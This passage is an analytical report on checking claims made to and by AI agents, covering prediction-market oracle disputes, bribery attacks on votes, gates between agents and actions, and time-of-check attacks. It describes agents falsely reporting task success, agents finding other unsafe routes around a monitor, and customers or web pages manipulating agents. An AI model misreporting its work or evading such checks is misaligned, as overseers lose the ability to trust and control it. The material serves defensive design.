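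Nobody had told the malicious agents in this test about the filter, and they pushed towards the very high or very low numbers that it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers could evade it. Success meant only that the honest agents ended with the same number, and no number was more correct than another.

Researchers have begun to adapt the classical methods from numbers to written answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent judges for itself how much confidence the others' answers deserve, because a malicious agent could overstate its own confidence. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe a system in which some agents write answers and others score them from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether an answer invents facts. A program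 combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits the influence of a dishonest minority of scorers.

In these designs, as in the filter, ordinary code combines the answers or scores that the models supply. This is sensible because code follows a fixed procedure and can't be persuaded to depart from it. But Jo and Park's system assumes that honest agents don't make wildly unusual errors, and an error they share doesn't look unusual. If five honest scorers all treat a customer's message as proof of an approval, they will all give the answer "pay the refund" a high score, and its score in the geometric median will also be high.

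## Settling questions no program can check

A panel of AI models can vote to pay a refund without settling whether the customer deserves an exception to the policy. No record contains the answer, because it is a judgment, like whether a translation is good enough or whether a delay breaches a contract. A designer therefore has to choose a procedure for making such judgments. The main options are to require a deposit from people who submit answers, give others time to dispute those answers, hold a vote, or appoint a judge.

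Prediction markets use all of these, often with large sums at stake. People trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone has to decide whether it happened. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, leaves this to its own staff, who, according to Kota, check sources named in advance and refer ambiguous cases to a committee. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, uses a service called UMA that combines deposits, a dispute period and a vote.

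### How an optimistic oracle works

UMA runs an *optimistic oracle*, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it, with a deposit, before a deadline. A typical Polymarket question goes through these steps:

1. Polymarket publishes the question with rules that name a source of information, an end date and the treatment of unusual cases. If the rules and the title differ, the rules decide.
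2. Once the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer and a deposit, typically $750.
3. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by putting down the same amount.
4. If nobody does, the answer stands. The proposer gets the deposit back and earns a reward.
5. If someone does, a new round of proposals begins. A dispute in that round sends the question to the holders of UMA's token.
6. The token holders vote, with more weight for those who have staked (locked up) more tokens. They submit their votes in sealed form and reveal them later. An answer needs 65% to pass.
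7. Polymarket's contracts pay the traders who hold the winning side.

The deposit and the two-hour period come from Polymarket's current documentation, which also says that anyone may propose an answer. But UMA moved in August 2025 to limit proposals to approved parties, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. OpenZeppelin, which audited UMA's newer software, describes controls that let administrators change the deposit, the waiting period and the list of approved proposers for individual questions.

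In a large market, the deposit does little to deter a false answer. Suppose a proposer would gain *G* if a false answer stood, would lose a deposit *D* if someone successfully disputed it, and expects that to happen with probability *s*. Lying pays on average if

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sD*.

If a false answer would gain someone $100,000 and the deposit is $750, lying pays unless the chance of a successful dispute is above 99.3%. Most of the protection comes from traders on the other side, who have a reason to watch because they will lose money if the false answer stands. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* points out that the design assumes someone is available to dispute a wrong proposal, and introduces an account of a baseball market that paid the wrong side.

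An AI agent could follow the same procedure by announcing what it intends to do and waiting for objections. But a refund has no traders on the other side, so the retailer would have to assign an employee to watch the announcements. Waiting also helps only if the objector can see the evidence and the action can be delayed.

### How often people dispute an answer

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) traced proposals on five versions of Polymarket's contracts up to 30 November 2025. There were 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. On the newest version, people disputed 0.26% of first proposals, compared with 2.6% on an earlier version. A new proposal usually followed a first dispute within an hour. After a second dispute, the median time to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version.

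On the newest contracts, more than 99.7% of first proposals matched the final result in each of the last three months of data. This isn't good evidence that the answers were right, because an undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final result. The proposals also came from few accounts, and one address submitted 45% of them in November 2025.

Most disputes that reach a vote seem to be about timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,323 UMA votes by their final decision. In 53.9% of them it was "too early", meaning that the rules did not yet allow an answer. Another 24.8% ended in "yes", 19.3% in "no" and 2.0% in "unknown". An agent that has to judge whether an event has happened should therefore be able to answer "not yet".

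### A clear question and an ambiguous one

A disputed ruling can go wrong because someone controls the vote or because the question has no clear answer. Two Polymarket cases from 2025 show the difference.

The first market was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and it had about $7 million in trading volume. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "yes" as the answer in March. Others disputed the answer, but the token holders upheld it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens swayed the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome had gone against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

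Clearer wording would probably not have helped, since the public evidence already pointed to "no". The weakness was that anyone can gain voting power by buying tokens, and a few holders have most of it. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer.

Liu and colleagues work out how much stake a vote needs. If an attacker could gain π from a false ruling, and an answer passes with a share α of the stake, then the total stake *W* should satisfy

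α*W* ≥ π.

UMA's threshold is 65%, so a market in which someone could gain $6.5 million needs at least $10 million of stake behind the vote to keep cheating from being profitable. The researchers estimated the possible gain from the bets outstanding and found that in 24 of 3,029 markets, it was worth more than the stake needed to control the vote.

Even a large enough stake deters cheating only if cheaters lose it. UMA has no higher authority to overrule a corrupt majority and confiscate its tokens. It relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt ruling would lower the token's price. Liu and colleagues propose a second review by a trusted body, which could take the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate traders.

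That remedy would not have worked for the second market, which asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the market's trading volume at over $200 million. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the token holders settled on "no". Many traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied.

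The voters may have had selfish motives, but nobody can prove it from their answer, because "no" was a reasonable reading. A reviewer would have had no objective basis for taking anyone's stake. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and exclude ambiguous questions from their guarantee.

A designer can tell the two problems apart by asking whether informed people with no money at stake would agree on the answer. If so, the system needs better protection against whoever can control the decision. If not, someone needs to define the terms, preferably before anybody has an interest in the result.

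This kind of ambiguity recurs. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether opening Polymarket's US platform to a few testers counted as going "live". In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market argued over whether an interim US-Iran agreement met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the decision was up to token holders, nine of whom had half the voting power.

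A question's rules can define a difficult term by deferring to a named source. A current Polymarket question concerns activity in bitcoin wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified creator. Nobody can verify who owns those wallets, so the rules use labels from Arkham, an analytics firm. This avoids arguments over ownership, but people can still dispute the outcome. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that people challenged two "yes" proposals, which sent the question to final review in December 2026.

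### Voting for what others will say

UMA penalises voters on the losing side. This gives them a reason to pay attention, but it also rewards them for predicting the majority instead of reporting what they believe. Suppose a voter thinks Zelensky wore a suit but expects a 70% chance that most others will vote "no". An honest "yes" vote has only a 30% chance of avoiding the penalty, so the voter does better by voting "no".

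Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize for picking the faces that other readers will pick. The system often works anyway, because the truth is usually a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose without consulting one another because they expect everyone else to choose it. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* adds that voters may be afraid to choose the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. The system is also weaker when a question is ambiguous, because no answer stands out.

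In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described how a conditional bribe could exploit such a vote. Suppose the true answer is "no", and each voter earns $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $11 to each person who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins.

| Choice | Payment if "no" wins | Payment if "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "no" | $10 | $0 |
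| Vote "yes" without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "yes" with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting "yes" pay more whichever side wins. If all the voters reason this way, "yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing. The name comes from the promised payment, which is the normal reward *P* plus a small extra, epsilon.

The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible, and can lock that money in a smart contract that pays automatically. With 99 voters, at most 49 can vote "yes" and still lose, so $539 is enough. Sealed votes don't prevent the attack, because the contract can read them once the voters reveal them.

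The voters could take the attacker's $539 and still have "no" win if exactly 49 of them voted "yes". But they would have to coordinate, and each honest voter would earn more by being one of the 49. The model includes only the voters' payments, but some voters also care about the truth, and large token holders have a reason to protect the token's price. A small holder has less reason to resist the bribe, since one small vote rarely changes the outcome.

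*Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that a contract's price reflects both what traders think happened and how they expect the token holders to vote. An AI agent that reads a price of 90 cents as a 90% chance that an event occurred could therefore be misled when traders expect the vote to produce the wrong result.

### AI models as judges

An AI model has no tokens to protect and can review a case in seconds. Kota's study, in which debate made three AI judges less accurate, also tested them without debate. It took its questions from Kalshi and treated the exchange's rulings as the correct answers. The models were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, although the results tables call the first GPT-4o. Each model received up to ten search results per question and answered yes or no with a confidence score.

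When the models answered independently and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the panel was right 83.43% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Three equally good models with independent errors would have reached about 91%. Accuracy ranged from 92.9% on sports to 58.0% on companies, with cryptocurrency at 66.1%.

The study's own counts cast doubt on Kota's suggestion that persuasion explains the lower accuracy after debate. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap existed before the debate started. In the debate run, all three models initially agreed on 1,002 questions and were right on 80.24% of them, while in the run without debate, unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time. Something else probably differed between the two runs, so the result is weak evidence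 against debate.

Besides persuasion, Kota identifies four types of failure:

- **Missing evidence.** The search results listed several hosts of a television show but left out the one in question, so all three models answered "no".
- **Confusion about time.** The models had to say whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99. They found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that it had not.
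- **Invention.** Asked whether the word "star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, one model decided that the question was about a performer named Star.
- **Shared bias.** The evidence suggested that a bill would cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. All three models answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

In several of these cases, the models treated missing evidence as evidence that the event had not happened. They also had no way to say they couldn't tell. Kota describes an AI tool from UMA that can answer "too early" when the evidence is insufficient, which seems a better design. But the tool also compares its answers with Polymarket's live prices, which partly reflect how traders expect UMA to rule.

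The most useful result helps decide when to hand a case to a person. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right on 97.87% of questions. This rule settled 563 questions, or 47% of the total, with about 12 errors. When the models agreed with lower confidence, accuracy fell to 75.42%. When they disagreed, accuracy was 57.82%, and high confidence didn't improve it.

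A designer could reasonably use such a rule to sort cases after testing it on new questions. That testing is needed because Kota measured accuracy on the same questions used to set the threshold. Kota's test also had no dishonest party, whereas in a refund dispute the customer writes much of the evidence.

Wen and colleagues tested five AI models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, which are harder cases. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's final ruling 89.58% of the time, and the worst 71.43%. These figures measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. A model that said Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal would have matched the ruling but been wrong. The researchers also only instructed the models not to read anything published after the ruling, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

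The same study asked models to predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from wording. The models may instead have been poor at spotting ambiguity, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model to approve a question's wording in advance.

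Within a company, an appointed person is usually a better last resort than a vote. The retailer can choose a manager who gains nothing from the refund, can see the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, and has to give a reason. The manager may still be wrong, but the company knows who made the decision and can let the customer appeal to someone else.

### What an uncheckable claim is worth

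Whoever decides must still judge how much to believe the claimant. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel analysed how much such a message can reveal when the speaker and the listener want different things.

Suppose damage has reduced a kettle's value by some amount between $0 and $120, with every amount equally likely. The retailer wants to refund exactly the loss. The customer knows the loss and wants $12 more than that. The retailer can't rely on an exact figure from the customer, because the customer would add $12 to it. If the retailer then subtracted $12, the customer would add more.

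The customer can still communicate something by choosing between two broad descriptions:

- "Minor damage" means a loss below $36, and the retailer pays $18, the average for that range.
- "Serious damage" means a loss above $36, and the retailer pays $78.

A customer who has lost exactly $36 wants $48. Both payments are $30 away from that amount, so this customer has no reason to prefer either description. Customers who lost less do better by saying "minor", and those who lost more do better by saying "serious", so everyone has a reason to choose the true description.

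In this version of the model, *N* descriptions can work only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1,

where *b* is the extra amount the customer wants divided by the full range. Here *b* is 12/120, or 0.1, which allows two descriptions. If the customer wanted only $3 extra, four would work. At $30 or more, the customer's words reveal nothing.

A customer who wants as much money as possible is past that limit. So is a contractor or AI agent that is rewarded whenever it reports that its work is good. The model leaves out people's reluctance to lie and their concern for their reputation, so claims in practice are usually more informative than it predicts.

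Changing what the claimant stands to gain can make such a claim more reliable, but asking for more detail won't. If the retailer offers a replacement kettle instead of $120, a customer whose kettle works has less reason to say it is broken. Similarly, a company can base part of a translator's pay on a later review by the readers, so the translator gains less by praising a bad translation.

### When silence is evidence

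Claimants often have evidence that they can withhold but can't forge. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under certain conditions, a listener can learn the truth just by assuming that any evidence a claimant withholds is unfavorable to the claimant.

Suppose an agent is hiring a translator. Every applicant has a certified score between 0 and 100 from an independent test, with all scores equally likely, and can show it or keep quiet. If the agent assumes that silent applicants have the average score of 50, everyone above 50 will show theirs. The silent applicants then average 25, so everyone above 25 has a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only an applicant with a score of zero has nothing to gain by showing it.

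This suggests that if a claimant has relevant evidence and could easily show it but doesn't, the agent should assume the evidence is unfavourable. This rule depends on several assumptions, which the agent should check before applying it.

**The claimant has the evidence.** Some applicants may never have taken the test, and they can't prove that they didn't. Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that people with bad results can then hide among those with none. If a share *q* of applicants have a score, and having one is unrelated to ability, the value *t* that the agent should assign to silence, as a fraction of the maximum score, solves

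*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0.

If every claimant has a score, an agent should estimate the score of a claimant who doesn't report one at 0 points. If 90% have a score, the estimate should be about 24, and if half do, about 41. An agent should therefore ask for evidence that nearly every honest claimant would have.

The AI judges in Kota's study ignored this condition. When their search results didn't mention an event, they concluded that it hadn't happened, although nobody had chosen to withhold the evidence. PCM avoids this mistake by treating a claim with no evidence as unproven, not false.

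**The claimant can't forge the evidence.** A photograph of a broken kettle no longer meets this condition, because AI tools can produce a convincing fake. The kettle itself is much harder to fake. A certificate from the testing organisation meets the condition if the agent can check its signature.

**The customer loses little by showing the evidence.** A customer might refuse to share a bank statement because it reveals private spending, or refuse to return a kettle because postage costs $20. The agent should ask for the least intrusive evidence that would settle the question, and the retailer should pay the postage.

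**The claimant knows how the agent will interpret silence.** Claimants can respond to the agent's suspicion only if they expect it. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who received no information were not suspicious enough, and those with poor results took advantage by staying silent. The agent should state plainly what it needs, by when, and what will happen if it doesn't receive it.

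The kettle on order 81 meets these conditions fairly well. A customer who says it arrived broken will usually still have it, so the retailer can ask for it back and send a prepaid label. If the customer ignores the request, the agent has a good reason to withhold the refund. If the customer replies that they threw the kettle away because it gave off sparks, they have an innocent explanation for not returning it, and the manager should decide.

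## Placing the check between the agent and the action

An agent can have a good reason to withhold a refund and still pay it, because the customer has talked it into paying. Evidence protects the money only if it determines whether the payment goes out. A designer can put the check in three places:

- in the agent's instructions, which tell it to verify facts before acting
- in an extra step, in which the agent gathers evidence about the action it has planned
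- in a *gate*, a program between the agent and its action that reads the state and admits or refuses the action

With an instruction or an extra step, the agent still judges the evidence. A gate takes that judgment out of its hands.

### Why instructions are not enough

The verification prompts that Yang and colleagues tried had little effect, but their agents could only recheck the state through a corrupted tool. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) let agents query the true state at any time while solving planning problems, such as moving patients between hospital beds. The instructions advised the agents to query the state when unsure and warned that an impossible action would end the run. The agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable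 problems.

The agents could in principle have worked out the state from their earlier actions, so skipping a query wasn't always careless. They also ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, and current models may check more often. Having the same model review each action in a separate call hardly helped, with impossible actions ending 66% of the runs with a reviewer and 67% without one. This was because the reviewing call had only the same history as the acting agent and, unlike the agent, couldn't query the state.

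*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with two kinds of program. Agents in a simulated bank had to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. With files of written procedures, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke this rule in 15.6% of tasks, down from 41.7%, but it also completed fewer tasks.

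One of the programs tracked which phase a conversation had reached and allowed changes only in the later phases. It sometimes misidentified the phase and let unverified changes through. The other program gated the tools and blocked every change until a verification had succeeded. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

| Method | Tasks with an unverified change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
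| Ordinary instructions | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Program that tracks the phase | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Gate on every tool that changes data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The agent made 467 changes through the gate, all of them after verification. The gate raised the cost of a task from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations got longer. Lim and colleagues tested it on only one model, but the reason it worked should hold for others. The rule applied to the action itself, so it didn't depend on how the agent or the program interpreted the conversation.

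### What a persuaded agent cannot change

A language model reads its instructions and the customer's story as parts of the same text. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) points out that a rule in a prompt competes with the dialogue history and every other instruction. A gate between the agent and the action receives only the proposed action and the current state, so the customer's story can change what the agent proposes, but the gate checks that proposal without the story.

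Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on simulated airline bookings. In one task, the customer lies about a time to get a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid. Agents with the gates handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. Reddy and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that a better prompt could not have helped, on the grounds that the lie misled the model about the facts and not about the rule. A prompt could have told the agent to look up the booking, but only the gate guarantees that the lookup happens.

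For a refund of $120 on order 81, a gate could read the order, Alice's approval and the list of earlier refunds. It would pay only if the logged-in customer had placed the order, the approval covered it, and total refunds stayed within both the $200 limit and the price paid. The gate couldn't tell whether the kettle arrived broken, but it could require a recorded decision from the manager. Several conditions have to hold for it to work:

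- The agent has no other way to pay. The gate should therefore hold the payment credentials, much as the signer holds the keys in Proof-Carrying Messages.
- The agent doesn't supply the facts that the gate is testing. For example, the customer's identity should come from the login system, because a persuaded agent would fill in the wrong name.
- Neither the customer nor the agent can edit the records that the gate reads.
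- Someone has written a rule for the mistake in question. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* calls its own gate's guarantee one-sided, because passing the gate shows only that none of the listed obstacles applies.

### Looking for evidence against the action

Many mistakes, such as splitting a dinner bill with a guest who cancelled, break no written rule. An agent can catch some of these by taking an extra step to question its own plan. In BlackSwan, a method Oh and colleagues published in November 2026, the agent looks for evidence against its planned action. An agent using this method completed far more of the harder AppWorld tasks than one without checks.

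To find out why the method worked, the researchers varied two parts of it separately, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Question the agent asks | Writes its points down before testing | Forms them while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What does this action require? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors made almost no difference unless the agent first committed to a list. Writing the list first helped with either question, but it helped more when the agent was looking for errors.

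BlackSwan was also better at detecting when a task was about to fail. It rejected the final action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. *ACCORD*'s method, which approves an action unless an observation confirms a violation, rejected the final action in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. In 53.1% of *ACCORD*'s failures, the checks had never covered the app where the error was, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

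On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. The agent can also keep raising the same doubt when an instruction has two plausible readings, and Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user when this happens.

However, the model that planned the action also decides whether each doubt is justified. If it has accepted the customer's story, it may dismiss the doubt that matters. The AppWorld tasks didn't test this because they didn't include a customer who lies. The method is therefore best followed by a gate. The agent can find mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, and the gate blocks known forbidden actions if the agent reasons badly.

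### A false statement in a simulated settlement

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, August 2026) studies what happens when agents hold false beliefs but the gate that checks their actions uses accurate information. The experiment takes place in a simulated settlement whose five inhabitants draw water, mine ore and haul goods. A ledger system serves as the gate. It checks every act they attempt against the actual state of the simulated world, regardless of what the inhabitants believe. It adds valid acts to a permanent history and refuses the others with a reason.

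An outside source then told all five inhabitants the same falsehood about a batch of material that had never existed. The researchers varied only how much the inhabitants trusted the source. They ran each condition three times, and each run lasted a simulated week.

| Trust in the source | Effect of the statement | Futile acts per run | Acts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All five believed it | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
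| No trust check | All five believed it | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Negative | All five rejected it | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The ledger system rejected all 5,455 attempts. Marsden and colleagues could trace all but seven of them step by step to the false statement.

The gate protected the settlement's records, but inhabitants who believed the statement stayed wrong all week and wasted time acting on it. Distrustful inhabitants avoided this waste, but they would also have rejected a true statement from the same source, because inhabitants believed any source they trusted enough, whether or not the statement was true. In another experiment, an inhabitant formed a false belief on its own, without being lied to, and the system refused the resulting act an average of 828 times per run.

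The roughly 900 futile acts are weak evidence about language models, because these inhabitants were fixed programs with no code for learning from a refusal. In three runs, they tried 42, 41 and 39 times to get something that another inhabitant had reserved. A language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, stopped after one, one and three tries.

A sceptic could call the result circular, because the researchers built the ledger system to refuse invalid acts. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that the question is whether the property survives heavy use. That is a fair answer for the refusals, which thousands of attempts tested, but it doesn't cover everything they measured. For example, the language model reported completing a duty 2,581 times and was right every time, so the check against false reports never had to refuse one.

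Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one designed world with only three runs per condition, and that no capable agent was trying to get around the system. The last limit matters most for real gates. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, describe a study where a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study.

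In contrast, Reddy and colleagues found that their gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In their tasks, a forbidden cancellation would have failed the task anyway, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. A designer can't count on this gain when the agent has other ways to do the same damage, and should list every tool that could have the effect the gate is meant to prevent.

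The gate may also need to keep a record of earlier actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may change either a piece of software or the address that receives live traffic. Each change is harmless alone, but together they publish unreviewed code. A gate that examines only the current action can't detect whether the agent has already made the other change.

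### Making the check and the action one step

A fact can change after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. Security engineers call this gap *time of check to time of use*.

A smart contract can check a balance and move the money in a single transaction, so no other transaction can change the balance in between. If the check fails, none of the transaction takes effect. This protects only facts on the blockchain, and a price from an oracle may already be out of date. It also doesn't stop an attacker from staging the state that the contract checks, as the attack on Makina showed.

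An agent may think for several seconds between reading and acting. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday agent tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged that 56 left a gap someone could exploit. Rewording the user's request only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the two calls into one tool was more effective. In a test on a simulated workplace chat, it shortened the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

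In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used web pages to exploit the gap between an agent's decision and its action. In one type of attack, an agent decides to buy because the price is within the user's budget, and the page raises the price before the agent clicks. All ten agents they tested fell for attacks that changed a value or let a time limit expire.

For one of the agents, the researchers added a program that recorded changes to the page and cancelled the click if it found any. The attacks had worked in all 14 test cases, with or without a warning in the agent's prompt. With the program, they all failed. Because an agent can't freeze someone else's website, the page could still change during a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with a typical planning time of around 10 seconds. The shop could close the gap by having each order include the price the buyer agreed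 to and refusing the order if the price had changed.

The gap also causes trouble without an attacker. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. Each check reads 9 credits spent and allows the request, so the team spends 11. Two copies of the refund agent could pay order 81 twice in the same way.

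If the refunds and the payments are in one database, the gate can check and pay in a single database transaction. More often, another company makes the payment, in which case the gate can first reserve the refund by creating a record that can exist only once for that order and amount. It then sends the payment request with a unique reference, so the payment company can recognise and reject a repeat. If the payment fails, the gate has to release the reservation, or the customer will never get the money.

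*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested such final checks in 90 trials per model, in which an agent could lose its permission before acting. Some unauthorised changes went through on the unguarded routes, but none did where the system verified the permission and made the change in one step.

A simple version of this check gives each record a version number and refuses the action if the number has changed. This can block valid actions. In the same study, five models each sent two approved changes at once, and the first changed the version number, so the check refused the second. As the title of *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) suggests, a newer version doesn't always make an action wrong. If a colleague has corrected the customer's phone number, the refund is still right. The check should therefore confirm that the facts the refund depends on still hold, instead of refusing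 after any change.

### How a gate should refuse

A gate can return a *typed refusal*, which gives the reason in a fixed form, such as "approval expired", so that the agent can correct its request. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) reports on a gate that rejected calls to unavailable tools and listed the available ones. The model chose an available tool on its next turn in 78% of cases and asked the user in the rest.

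Giving a reason for a refusal doesn't help if the agent can't act on it. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. The designer can limit these repeated refusals by passing the case to a person after two or three for the same reason. Detailed reasons can also help a dishonest customer. An agent that repeats "no photograph on file" has told the customer what to fake, so the gate should give the agent only reasons the customer may hear and log the details for staff.

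The gate also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes between a definite refusal, an undecided case, and a case that must wait for new authorisation because something has changed. If the refund has already been paid, the refusal is final, but if the approval system is not responding, the agent should try again later.

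Reddy and colleagues let an action through if the gate crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. That is reasonable in a benchmark but dangerous for payments, because anyone who can crash the gate can get past it. The attackers in the KelpDAO theft exploited a similar weakness by making the honest sources unreachable. A gate that refuses whenever it can't read the evidence is safer, but then every outage stops all refunds. Refusing by default suits actions that are hard to reverse, while letting actions through is better kept for those that staff can easily undo.

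Rules can be wrong too. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, but another blocked 42 baggage changes, of which only two were real violations. Adding the gates to GPT-5.2 raised its overall success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but it did worse on some tasks. Before letting a new gate refuse anything, the designer should run it on past requests and have someone review what it would have blocked.

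Difficult cases can go to a person, but customers then have to wait, and a manager who sees hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. The gap between check and action also grows from seconds to hours. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* notes that a correct approval can be wrong by the time the system acts, because other payments have used up the budget. The gate should either reserve the money while the request waits or check again after the approval.

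### When the claim is "the task is done"

An agent's report that it has finished is also a claim. Another agent may close a ticket or start a deployment based on that report, so the next action depends on it being true.

Agents' reports of their own success are often false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports with the final state of the database in AppWorld. The types of agent that explicitly announce completion did so falsely in 75.8% of their failures. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to control a robot and then reported whether they had succeeded. An agent running Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two running Opus did so in 26.8% and 34.2%. Each agent had only 20 to 41 failures, so these rates are rough.

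Developers have noticed the problem in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false completion claims, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on its sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

An agent can also mislead itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send two colleagues their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the switch failed. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

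Checking the state is better than asking another model to read the transcript, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and its successors check the state by comparing the final database with a correct one prepared in advance. In the banking version that Lim and colleagues used, an agent scores 1 if the databases match and it made all the required tool calls, and 0 otherwise.

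This catches errors that leave no other trace. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Success on one run was also weak evidence of reliability. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of individual runs but completed only 8.0% of the tasks in all five runs.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a correct database to compare the result with, so the designer has to describe what the correct result would be. *World State Generator* (2026) gives each goal as a sentence for the agent and as a check for a program to run. If the instruction is to put an invoice through for payment, the program looks up that invoice's status in the final table. A check for the refund could require exactly one new payment of $120 on order 81 to the right account, and no other changes.

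*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write down, before each step, a condition that should be true after it, and then test that condition. On a travel-planning benchmark, this method met 97.4% of the hard constraints, such as the budget, 14.8 percentage points more than the previous system. But a language model does the testing, so an ordinary program is safer for checking a payment.

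### Rewards and tests

Developers also use final-state checks in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. If the reward depended on the model's own report, the model would learn to report success. A reward that a program computes from the outcome removes that incentive, but it doesn't necessarily teach honesty.

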